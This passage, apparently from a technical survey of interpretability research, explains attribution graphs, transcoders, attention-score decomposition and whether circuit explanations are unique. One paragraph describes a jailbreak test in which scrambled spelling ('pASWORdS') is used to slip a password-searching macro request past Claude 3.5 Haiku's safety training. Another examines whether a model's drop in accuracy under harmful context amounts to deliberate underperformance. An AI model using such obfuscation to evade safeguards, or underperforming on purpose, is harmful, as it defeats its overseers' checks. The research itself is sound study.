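|---|---|
| Original layer | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) |
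| Transcoder | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) |

Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

In this case, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating the full matrices would take far too much compute for a large model. But the penalty is proportional to the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² over random vectors v, which takes little compute to estimate.

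In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, though the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted. Olah presents this result as preliminary and describes two complications. First, a transcoder can achieve a misleadingly good match by using barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian a lot but add little to the sparsity loss. Second, if the original model uses superposition, we may not want a perfect match, because we expect a concept spread over ten neurons to add one large component to the Jacobian and nine small ones that only reflect other concepts sharing those neurons.

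Sparsity also makes matching harder. Each active feature reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so the rank of the transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features. In the invented example, the original's Jacobian has rank 3 at p, but the transcoder has one active feature, so its Jacobian has rank 1.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues tested an alternative whose units are whole linear transformations, so one active unit can contribute many ranks. On the 18-layer model, its Jacobians were much more similar to those of the original MLP layer than were those of a transcoder with the same number of active units. Larger transcoders also appeared to have less faithful Jacobians, which fits the perturbation results. However, a transformation's function is harder to interpret than a feature's, and the resulting graphs are more unwieldy.

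### Two steps that become one

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by skipping a step. In another toy model, researchers set the weights by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

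i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If a and b are equal, both e and f are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer therefore gives i = 1 only if both XORs are true.

The researchers trained transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer transcoder learned both steps. The cross-layer transcoder also reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but the only features it ever activated were eight in the first layer, which act as a lookup table. Four of these each detect one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. The other four detect when one of the XORs is false.

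For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), a feature of the first kind could be

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is active on this input and on none of the other 15. It can write e = 1 and g = 1 to the first layer's output and i = 1 to the second layer's. An attribution graph would then show a direct path from the inputs to i that doesn't go through e or g.

We can expose the mistake by setting e to zero. In the original model, i falls from 1 to 0, because 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. According to the graph, i doesn't depend on e, so it should remain 1.

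Olah's argument about matching every step is weaker here. The cross-layer transcoder matches the output of every layer, but a first-layer feature can write directly to the second layer's output, so the transcoder needs only one nonlinear step where the original model has two.

### Why training favours the shortcut

On (1, −1, 1, −1), a faithful transcoder would need three active features, for e, g and i. The lookup table needs only one, and letting this feature write to an extra layer adds little to the sparsity loss.

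This is because the loss depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 for each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √N. Before the tanh is applied, one feature that writes to four layers therefore has a penalty of 2, while four separate features with the same activation have a total penalty of 4. The tanh reduces the penalty for the shortcut further, because the penalty on a single feature levels off however many layers it writes to.

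A possible remedy is to sum the individual lengths of the decoder vectors, so that writing to four layers would incur a penalty of 4. In an informal trial with transcoders for Qwen 3, this had little effect on the number of active features in each layer. Another option, letting features write only to the next few layers, would prevent the longest shortcuts, but a feature could still skip steps within its range.

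### Signs of the shortcut in language models

A language model has far too many possible inputs for a complete lookup table, so the toy model may exaggerate the problem. We also don't know the true steps of a language model well enough to check for the shortcut, so the evidence is indirect.

The researchers who built the Boolean model trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had a similar number in every layer. In the attribution graphs they computed for Gemma-2-2B, all layers contributed about equally to the top logit when they used per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder.

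We would expect this if cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but we would also expect some of it if they worked as intended. They are meant to represent a concept once, in an early layer, when the original model only repeats it in later ones. A feature moves contributions to earlier layers whether it replaces such a repetition or skips a step that the original model performs.

In one example, Gemma-2-2B correctly continues the MIT software licence with "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph shows features for forms of the word "sell" and features for lists of present-tense verbs, which together promote "sell". The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the cross-layer graph. Most of that graph's paths lead straight from features in the first two layers to the output, as if the model had memorised the text.

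The verb-list features are not specific to this licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and doing so on an invented licence also changed the form of the predicted verb. So Gemma's output is sensitive to these features in a way the cross-layer graph doesn't show. This doesn't prove that the per-layer graph correctly describes how the model recalls the licence, because suppressing a feature can disturb the output without showing how the model normally produces it.

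A better test would block the connection between two layers without removing either layer's own contribution to the output. The behaviour should persist if the later layer only repeats the earlier layer's result, but fail if the later layer needs that result to compute something new. Blocking the connection in the Boolean model makes it impossible to compute i.

One reader of the Boolean result replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The transcoder is right on all 16 valid inputs, so testing for wrong predictions would require other inputs, such as b = −0.6 in place of −1. On its own, the lookup feature above would then write 0.6 to g, although g doesn't depend on b and should stay at 1. But two different methods can also agree on every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do when we multiply numbers.

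If we only want to predict the model's output, its method may not matter. But if we ask whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step, a graph that skipped the step would give the wrong answer even if it always predicted the right city. The disagreement shrinks if we also count predictions about interventions. For example, the Boolean transcoder makes no mistakes on valid inputs, but it fails when we set e to zero.

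## Completeness: what the graph leaves out

An attribution graph could lack the step that determined the output even if every edge in it matched the original model. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness with two scores, both of which compare the influence of tokens and features with that of error nodes.

### The completeness and replacement scores

Both scores use the same shares as the ranking of nodes, where the inputs of each node add up to one. Let I(t) be the influence of node t on the logit, with I = 1 for the logit itself. Then

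completeness = Σₜ I(t) × (1 − share of t's input from error nodes) / Σₜ I(t)

replacement = Σ I(token), over all tokens of the prompt

The sums for completeness run over the logit and all active features.

If we trace influence back from the logit, every path ends either at a token or at an error node. The replacement score is the share that ends at tokens. In the toy graph, the tokens "Dallas", "capital" and "state" have influences of 0.4, 0.25 and 1/12, so the replacement score is about 0.73. The completeness score is

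(1 × 5/6 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1) / 1.75 ≈ 0.85

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. It counts the step from the Texas feature to the logit as explained even if an error node activated the Texas feature. The replacement score gives no credit for a path that traces back to an error node, however many of its steps are explained.

Because both scores use absolute values, they can understate how much is missing. Error nodes contributed 0.64 of the toy logit's 2.0, or 32%. The replacement score counts the −0.2 from "state" as +0.2, which raises the total to 2.4 and lowers the error nodes' share to 27%.

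For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report these values for their 18-layer model:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, but the replacement scores differ widely, and path length can account for most of that difference. If a fraction c of the input at each step comes from something other than an error node, then about cⁿ of the influence remains after n steps. With the average path lengths given earlier, 2.3 and 3.7 steps, this predicts replacement scores of 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. This rough calculation suggests that the cross-layer graph scores better mostly because its paths have fewer steps at which errors can enter, rather than because it accounts for each step better.

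This is a problem if the transcoder skipped some of those steps. The lookup table in the Boolean example reconstructs both layers perfectly, so its graph has no error nodes and a replacement score of 1, even though the graph leaves out a step that the original model performs.

Values for open models show other ways to raise the score. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 36 layers, and averaged the scores over 100 prompts. The transcoders differ in how they limit the number of active features:

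| Limit on active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| one budget per batch of text | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| one budget across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

The transcoder with learned thresholds reconstructs the MLP outputs worst but has the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes. At the extreme, a graph made of all the model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out. Such a graph has no errors because it approximates nothing, but it is little easier to read than the printout of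 the Dallas run.

A replacement model that matches the original model's outputs more closely doesn't necessarily get a higher replacement score either. The August 2025 review of the field by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others describes fine-tuning transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

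### When the trail ends at an error node

In one test, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for an Office macro that searches for passwords, scrambling the spelling and capitals ("pASWORdS") to get the request past the model's safety training. The model refuses, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features at the end of the prompt. These errors also have causes in the original model, because the part of an MLP output that the transcoder misses depends on the layer's input just as the rest does.

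Ameisen and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because the scrambled prompt is unlike the transcoder's training text. Average scores on ordinary text may therefore be a poor guide to unusual prompts, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write such prompts on purpose.

Errors also vary by layer. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base the same number of active features, the transcoder left under 4% of the variance unexplained in the last layer but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Reallocating some of the active features to these layers reduced their unexplained variance by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Features in the middle layers are also the hardest for people to label, so a graph may be weakest where the computation is most abstract.

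The size of an error doesn't determine how much it matters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction for each layer's output. This model reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, yet its predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct evidently makes little difference to the output. So a large error node may contain nothing important, and the fact we are looking for may be in a small one.

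### What was copied, but not why

Even a graph without error nodes can omit the step that decided the output, if that step determined where the model attended. In one prompt, the writer remembers enjoying "visiting Aunt Sally" and then starts a sentence about sad times, which breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". In the attribution graph, strong edges connect the "Sally" features at the name's first mention to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that the model copied the name from earlier in the prompt, which we could have guessed, but not why it copied "Sally" rather than "visiting".

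The same gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question. Asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the prompt and to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it has no path showing how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The graph would look much the same if the model had picked the option at random. Ameisen and colleagues separately found three features that respond to the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these play a crucial role.

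This gap doesn't lower the scores, because fixing the attention patterns creates no error nodes. A graph in which all influence ran directly from "Sally" to the logit would have a replacement score of 1. The averages for Qwen3-8B-Base don't cover repetitions like this one, because Zhuo and colleagues followed Ameisen and colleagues in excluding prompts whose next token had already appeared in the text.

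### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. It has to show which attention heads carried the information along an edge between token positions, and why those heads attended where they did.

The method begins by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. This writes each vector as a sum of feature directions v, scaled by their activations f, plus a constant and an error. Substituting these sums into the formula for an attention score gives

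score(i, j) = Σ_q Σ_k f_q(i) f_k(j) (v_q · QK · v_k) / √d + terms with constants and errors

Each term in the double sum pairs a feature at the attending position i (the query) with a feature at a position j that i may attend to (the key). Suppose a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3, and the product of their directions through QK, after division by √d, is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the product were −0.5, the pair would subtract 3. The terms add up exactly to the score, and a researcher can read them from largest to smallest.

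We also need to know which heads to examine. For an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t in the next layer, the contribution of head h is

loading(h) = f_s f_t (v_s · OV_h · v_t) × attention weight of h

This is simple only if the edge crosses a single attention layer. The number of routes through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, but edges through MLP layers are then not linear, unlike with transcoders, and may describe the model's behaviour only for very small changes. They also tried two ways of combining transcoders with features for attention layers, but errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs.

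For "Aunt Sally", the method shows two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt", because features for a first name pair with features for a title before a name. These heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only in the computation that determines where the chosen heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

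On the multiple-choice question, the new method fills the gap in attention by showing that the relevant heads attend to the correct option because of the "correct answer" features there. They attend to it more strongly when features at the end of the prompt indicate that the model has to choose an option. Moving the "correct answer" features to a different option changed the model's answer. However, the researchers couldn't fully trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war contribute, but error nodes hide how information from the question reached the option.

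Sometimes two answers differ almost entirely because different attention heads carry the information. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, features at "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and the differences between these source features don't explain the result. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour is right, and another set does when it is wrong. Swapping the colour features only where these heads read them was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". A graph with fixed attention patterns would show information from "banana" leading to both answers, but not the comparison that made the answers differ.

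### A refusal that works through attention

The decomposition also helped explain a failure that a standard graph would probably not have shown. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a November 2025 study of 129 two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy dropped to 48.1% when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question.

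The researchers checked whether the harmful context had changed which option the model represented as correct. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option. But the heads that normally select the answer now attended about equally to both options, often slightly more to the wrong one. The failure therefore occurred before the answer reached the end of the prompt, not in a later step that reversed it.

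One query-side feature, "refuse and redirect", stood out. On ordinary text, it activates when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the heads that select the answer, it pairs with features for harmful phrases and lowers attention to them. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features.

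Suppressing this one feature brought accuracy back up to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some heads in the middle layers had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. The harm feature's role is less clear. Suppressing it on the correct option didn't reliably restore the answer, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic also reports that error terms interact with the refusal feature in ways nobody has fully described.

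Accuracy of 48.1% on two-option questions is what we would expect from guessing. A model that deliberately withheld the correct answer each time would score close to zero. The result fits better with a conflict that disrupts how the model selects an answer than with a strategy of choosing the wrong one. A graph that only traced the letter "A" back to option A would not have shown this.

### What can be traced in 2026

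*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that decomposes the attention between any two positions in real time. It can reveal steps that would be nearly impossible to guess from the text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". The decomposition pointed to features for Zambia at "a", and the researchers found that an earlier head had copied them there from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

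The method still explains attention scores but not the attention pattern, which also depends on competition between positions. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 4 and the only other position has a score of 1. The softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 95%. If the other score rises to 4, the weight drops to 50%, although every term in the decomposition for "Sally" is unchanged. A researcher can decompose the other scores too, but no method yet identifies which competitor mattered. Luger and colleagues note that when they study one pair of positions at a time, they would miss any rule of the form "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B".

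Explanations of single cases also don't reliably show the general rule an attention head follows. One head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the decomposition suggests that it does so for all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that nothing in the individual explanations had indicated.

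Other researchers replace attention layers with units that are easier to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined such units, called Lorsa, with transcoders in a two-layer transformer and produced a graph of how it continues repeated text. Lin and colleagues also use Lorsa units in the graphs they announced for Qwen3-1.7B. Each unit writes in a single direction, so Luger and colleagues expect a behaviour such as copying to be split across many units. The calculation of where a unit attends also remains complicated. ACC++ doesn't need learned features for attention, but it has gaps at MLP layers.

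Researchers can also change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to attend to fewer positions. In one comparison, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution in the retrained model, compared with more than forty in the original. Transcoders for both versions had replacement scores above 80%, so the scores barely reflect how much harder the original's attention is to explain. However, the simpler graphs describe the retrained model, and we would need more evidence to apply them to the original.

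### Features that stayed inactive

A model may also give an answer because features that would have stopped it were inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote replies saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names that suppress them. When someone asks what sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" features are inactive, and the model names a sport. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone it knows little about, we need to find out what kept those features inactive.

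The standard graph contains only active features, so this step has no node, and its absence lowers neither score. If we already suspect that a particular inactive feature matters, we can add it to the graph and calculate its inputs as usual. But it is hard to pick out that feature from tens of millions of others, nearly all of which are inactive simply because they are unrelated to the prompt.

The researchers narrowed the search by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, and one about an invented person, such as "Michael Batkin". They looked at features that were active in at least one prompt of a pair. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin but not for Jordan, so the comparison reveals them.

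Choosing the second prompt requires some idea of what might have made a difference. A comparison between Michael Jordan and another famous athlete would not have revealed the "can't answer" features, because those features would have been inactive for both. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time to see which inactive features switch on, which doesn't require such a guess.

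Removing one feature at a time to see which inactive features become active would miss features that several others suppress. In an invented example, a "can't answer" feature receives +4 because the prompt is a question and −6 from a feature for the name. Its total input is −2, so it is inactive, and removing the name feature raises the input to +4 and activates it. If a second name feature also contributes −6, the total is −8. Removing either name feature raises it only to −2, so the search would find nothing, although the two name features together are why the model answered.

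### How much may an explanation leave out?

No readable explanation can include everything, and many omissions are harmless. Ameisen and colleagues left the "maths problem" features out of their addition diagrams. These features are presumably as active for 36 + 58 as for 36 + 59, so they don't explain why the answer is 95 and not 94. But the graph for the multiple-choice question omits the step that selected B, and nothing else in the graph can replace it.

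The scores can't distinguish these cases, because they measure how much influence is missing and not what that influence did. If we dropped the capital feature from the toy graph and counted it as an error, the replacement score would fall from about 0.73 to 0.48. The same graph, with the same score, would still explain why the model answered "Austin" and not "Sacramento", but not why it named a city at all.

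Ameisen and colleagues suggest treating features that are active across a whole family of prompts as background and disregarding them. This works well if the prompts differ in whatever we want to explain. But if every question in the family comes with a statement of harmful intent, the "refuse and redirect" feature could be active in all of them, and we would discard the feature that caused the errors. The family also has to include the same questions without the statement.

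We could use pairs of prompts to test more directly whether a graph omits the deciding step. For example, we could put the error terms from the Oakland run into the local replacement model for Dallas, keeping the attention patterns fixed and letting the features respond. If "Austin" kept its lead over "Sacramento", the error terms would contain little that decided between the two cities. If the lead disappeared, the graph would be missing an important part of the answer, however high its score.

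The same test works for attention. If we run a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B with the attention patterns from an equally long question whose correct answer is C, we should expect the model to switch from B to C, based on the experiments with "correct answer" features. That would show that the choice depended on where the heads attended, which a standard graph takes as given.

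## Uniqueness: when several explanations pass the same tests

Even if a graph leaves out nothing important and passes every test we try, a different explanation could pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data are compatible with only one value. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, neither number is identifiable, however precisely we measured the sum. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. It examines whether exactly one explanation qualifies once we have fixed what we want to explain and what makes an explanation valid.

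*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has a minimal example in which the answer is no. A model has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A circuit passes the test if the model still gives the right outputs after we set every node outside the circuit to zero. All circuits output 0 when X is 0, so the other cases have to tell them apart:

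| Circuit | X = 1 | X = 0, but we set A to 1 | X = 0, but we set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| original model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs alone, three circuits pass. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no reasonable preference could break the tie because the two nodes are interchangeable. The two interventions single out the circuit with both nodes, because only it predicts both results.

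### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check a vast number of candidate explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and learned to compute the XOR of two inputs. They searched it in two ways:

- They listed every circuit that computes XOR without the rest of the network, then every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates. There were 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 readings each.
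- They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that match the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions, which swap activations between runs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different placements.

We can see where the many readings come from in another network of the same shape. One of its circuits has 24 valid readings. Call the circuit's two neurons in the first hidden layer p and q. Their activations depend on how many inputs are true:

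| True inputs | Activation of p | Activation of q |
|---|---|---|
| none | above 0.321 | above 0.693 |
| one | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 |
| both | below −0.003 | below 0.230 |

A logic gate has two values but each neuron has three levels, so we have to choose where to cut between true and false. Neuron p computes "not both" if we cut at −0.003 and "neither" if we cut at 0.321, and the same goes for q. In one valid reading, p is "not both" and q is "neither". A neuron in the next layer then computes "if not both, then neither", which is false only when exactly one input is true, and the output negates it. Another valid reading is the same except that p and q are swapped.

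Both readings are right for all four inputs, but we can distinguish them by taking p's activation from a run with no true inputs and putting it into a run with one. If p means "not both", it is true in both runs, so the output should stay 1. If p means "neither", the swap changes it from false to true, and the output should change to 0.

Interchange interventions on the whole network support the second reading. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four aligned perfectly, including "not both, and at least one". That formula has two perfect alignments. Both place "not both" at q, but one places "at least one" (the opposite of "neither") at p, and the other places it at a third neuron that the circuit leaves out. The stricter tests therefore removed only some of the ambiguity.

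Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but it did not clearly fall further beyond four gates. A bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These are toy networks, and language models may have fewer alternative explanations because they have to use their neurons for a huge number of tasks.

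### Thousands of defensible analyses of one task

To find the circuit for a task, researchers have to decide how to score connections, what to replace removed connections with, how to measure whether the circuit still works, and how large it may be. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale tested how much these decisions matter for GPT-2 Small on indirect-object sentences. Mahale pre-registered the study, recording the plan and success criteria before the main runs.

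Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published implementations. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about its size and about whether it lies mostly in early, middle or late layers. This produced 7,561 claims. For the other combinations, no circuit met the rule for choosing a size. Two combinations picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the circuit is large and lies mostly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it is small and lies mostly in late layers.

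Circuit size explains a good part of this. A third of the claims come from circuits with 10 edges and more than a quarter from circuits with 10,000. A circuit of the first size can overlap with one of the second by at most 0.1%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Accuracy also rose with size, from 51%, which is about what guessing between the two names would give, to 95%. Many of the small circuits therefore don't pass any serious test, and disagreement among them is not evidence that several good explanations exist.

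When Mahale compared only the claims about layers, and only between circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27.1%. It was 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the discovery methods do find something real. But 27.1% is still a lot for a question as coarse as whether the task happens early or late. Requiring everyone to use the same evaluation metric, the most influential single setting, would reduce overall disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%.

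The circuits were not interchangeable. If they were different samples of one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.015 overall and less than 0.05 at every size. These results all come from one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on a second model but had not run it when the paper appeared.

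### How many neurons does it take?

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for alternative explanations within groups of 12 MLP neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so all of them can be tested.

The first experiment, on Qwen3-0.6B, used two-option questions about capitals. Yavuz chose the neurons whose removal hurt the right answer most. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But resampling, which replaces the chosen neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, typically deviating by 0.12 from a typical size of 2.53. The model evidently relies on this constant signal, but there is no sign that it carries any information about Paris. Whether these neurons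 belong in an explanation of "Paris" therefore depends on which kind of ablation we use.

The second experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from three model families. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but a model first has to identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run where the prompt requested only the main character. The models then ranked "Simba" above "Scar". The same kind of change occurred in 28 of 32 cases across all questions and models, but never with random groups of neurons.

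Far fewer than 12 neurons were often enough to change the answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

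Simple arithmetic could produce this result. If each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 and the lead is 2.5, any three neurons change the answer, so there are 220 minimal subsets, many with no neuron in common. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. The mechanism is the same sum of 12 contributions in both cases. Sums of this kind, with some scaling, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets in the three models. So the alternatives don't necessarily show that a model has several mechanisms. Many different sets of neurons may be enough to change the answer even if there is only one answer to how much each neuron contributes.

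### What carries over to attribution graphs

None of these studies tested attribution graphs. They cover toy networks, circuits for a whole task and selected groups of neurons, and some of the problems they report don't arise for a graph of one prompt. Given the model, the prompt and the transcoder, a formula determines every edge. There is no search for a circuit and no choice of ablation, so two people who use the same software with the same settings get the same raw graph. The graph also isn't limited to the smallest sufficient set, so in the example with the two copying nodes, it would include both.

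Researchers make choices before and after this calculation. They first have to train a transcoder, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* shows that the features it learns can depend heavily on its random starting values. The paper compares pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differ only in these values. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, 30% of the features in one had a close match in the other, compared with only about 2% when each had a million. Weighted by how often features are active, the figures are 30% and 14%.

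Many of the features that recur closely match a single MLP neuron, which could make some parts of a graph more stable than others. In the last third of the layers, such features made up at least 40% of the graph's nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested, compared with at most a third in early layers. Graphs built directly from neurons also overlapped substantially with graphs built from transcoders. Many transcoder features had a counterpart neuron with similar connections that promoted similar tokens.

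The trend with size appears in sparse autoencoders as well as transcoders. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of autoencoder features with a match in a second training run fell from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 features to 54.5% in one of 32,768.

Pruning causes a milder problem, because graphs pruned to different sizes can look very different without contradicting each other. If a 27-node graph and a 55-node graph come from the same ranking, the smaller one only leaves out nodes that the larger one includes.

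Grouping leaves more freedom, and different groupings can pass the same test. For the Dallas prompt, the groups made by people and those made by Birardi and Paulo's program steered the model to "Austin" about equally well, so we can't use that test to decide which grouping better describes the original run.

### Direct tests of graph stability

The closest thing to a direct test is Li's *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026). Li trained sparse autoencoders on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M with several random seeds, and for each seed computed a graph of how the features in one layer affect those in the next. To compare the graphs from two seeds, Li wrote each feature from one seed as a combination of a few features from the other.

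| Comparison between two seeds | Share of the graph recovered |
|---|---|
| whole graph, each feature matched with at most one other | 0.22 |
| whole graph, each feature translated into a combination | 0.57 |
| active features only, translated from the other seed's full graph | 0.85 |
| active features only, translated from the other seed's active features | 0.47 |

The shares measure squared edge strength. The value of 0.85 suggests that the two graphs largely describe the same effects in different units. But an attribution graph normally shows only active features, and that restriction removes more than half of the total possible agreement. Most of the loss comes from features that are active in one autoencoder and just below the cutoff in the other. Restoring the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. So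 a node missing from a graph is weak evidence that the model didn't represent the concept.

Li's graphs cover two layers of a very small model and don't lead from a prompt to an answer. Other studies use full graphs but vary the prompt instead of the analysis. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) sorts nodes by how much their activations change under small edits to a prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used five wordings of each question and found that features were most active on the same token 85% to 98% of the time. This consistency supports the features' labels, but it doesn't test uniqueness, because if two wordings give different graphs, the model may have computed the answer differently, as GPT-2 does when the order of the names changes.

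A proper test would train several transcoders from different seeds, use each to build a graph for the same prompt, and give each graph to a different analyst. The analysts would write down what the model did and predict the results of the same interventions. We could then see whether their explanations agree, which matters more than whether their lists of features agree.

### Conflict or a difference in description

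Two explanations conflict if they predict different results for the same change to the model. If we can translate one into the other so that all their predictions match, they differ only in description.

By this standard, the two readings of p as "not both" and "neither" conflict, because they disagree about the swap. But two of the four formulas that aligned perfectly with the XOR network, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", don't conflict with each other. Each variable in one is the negation of a variable in the other, so exchanging the labels true and false turns one into the other. Méloux and colleagues counted them separately, so their totals somewhat overstate the disagreement.

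Features can differ in the same harmless way. Suppose the relevant part of the residual stream is the vector (3, 1), and a later feature reads it with the encoder vector (0.4, 0). One transcoder has features along the two axes, while another has them along the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

| Transcoder | Feature direction | Activation | Edge to the later feature |
|---|---|---|---|
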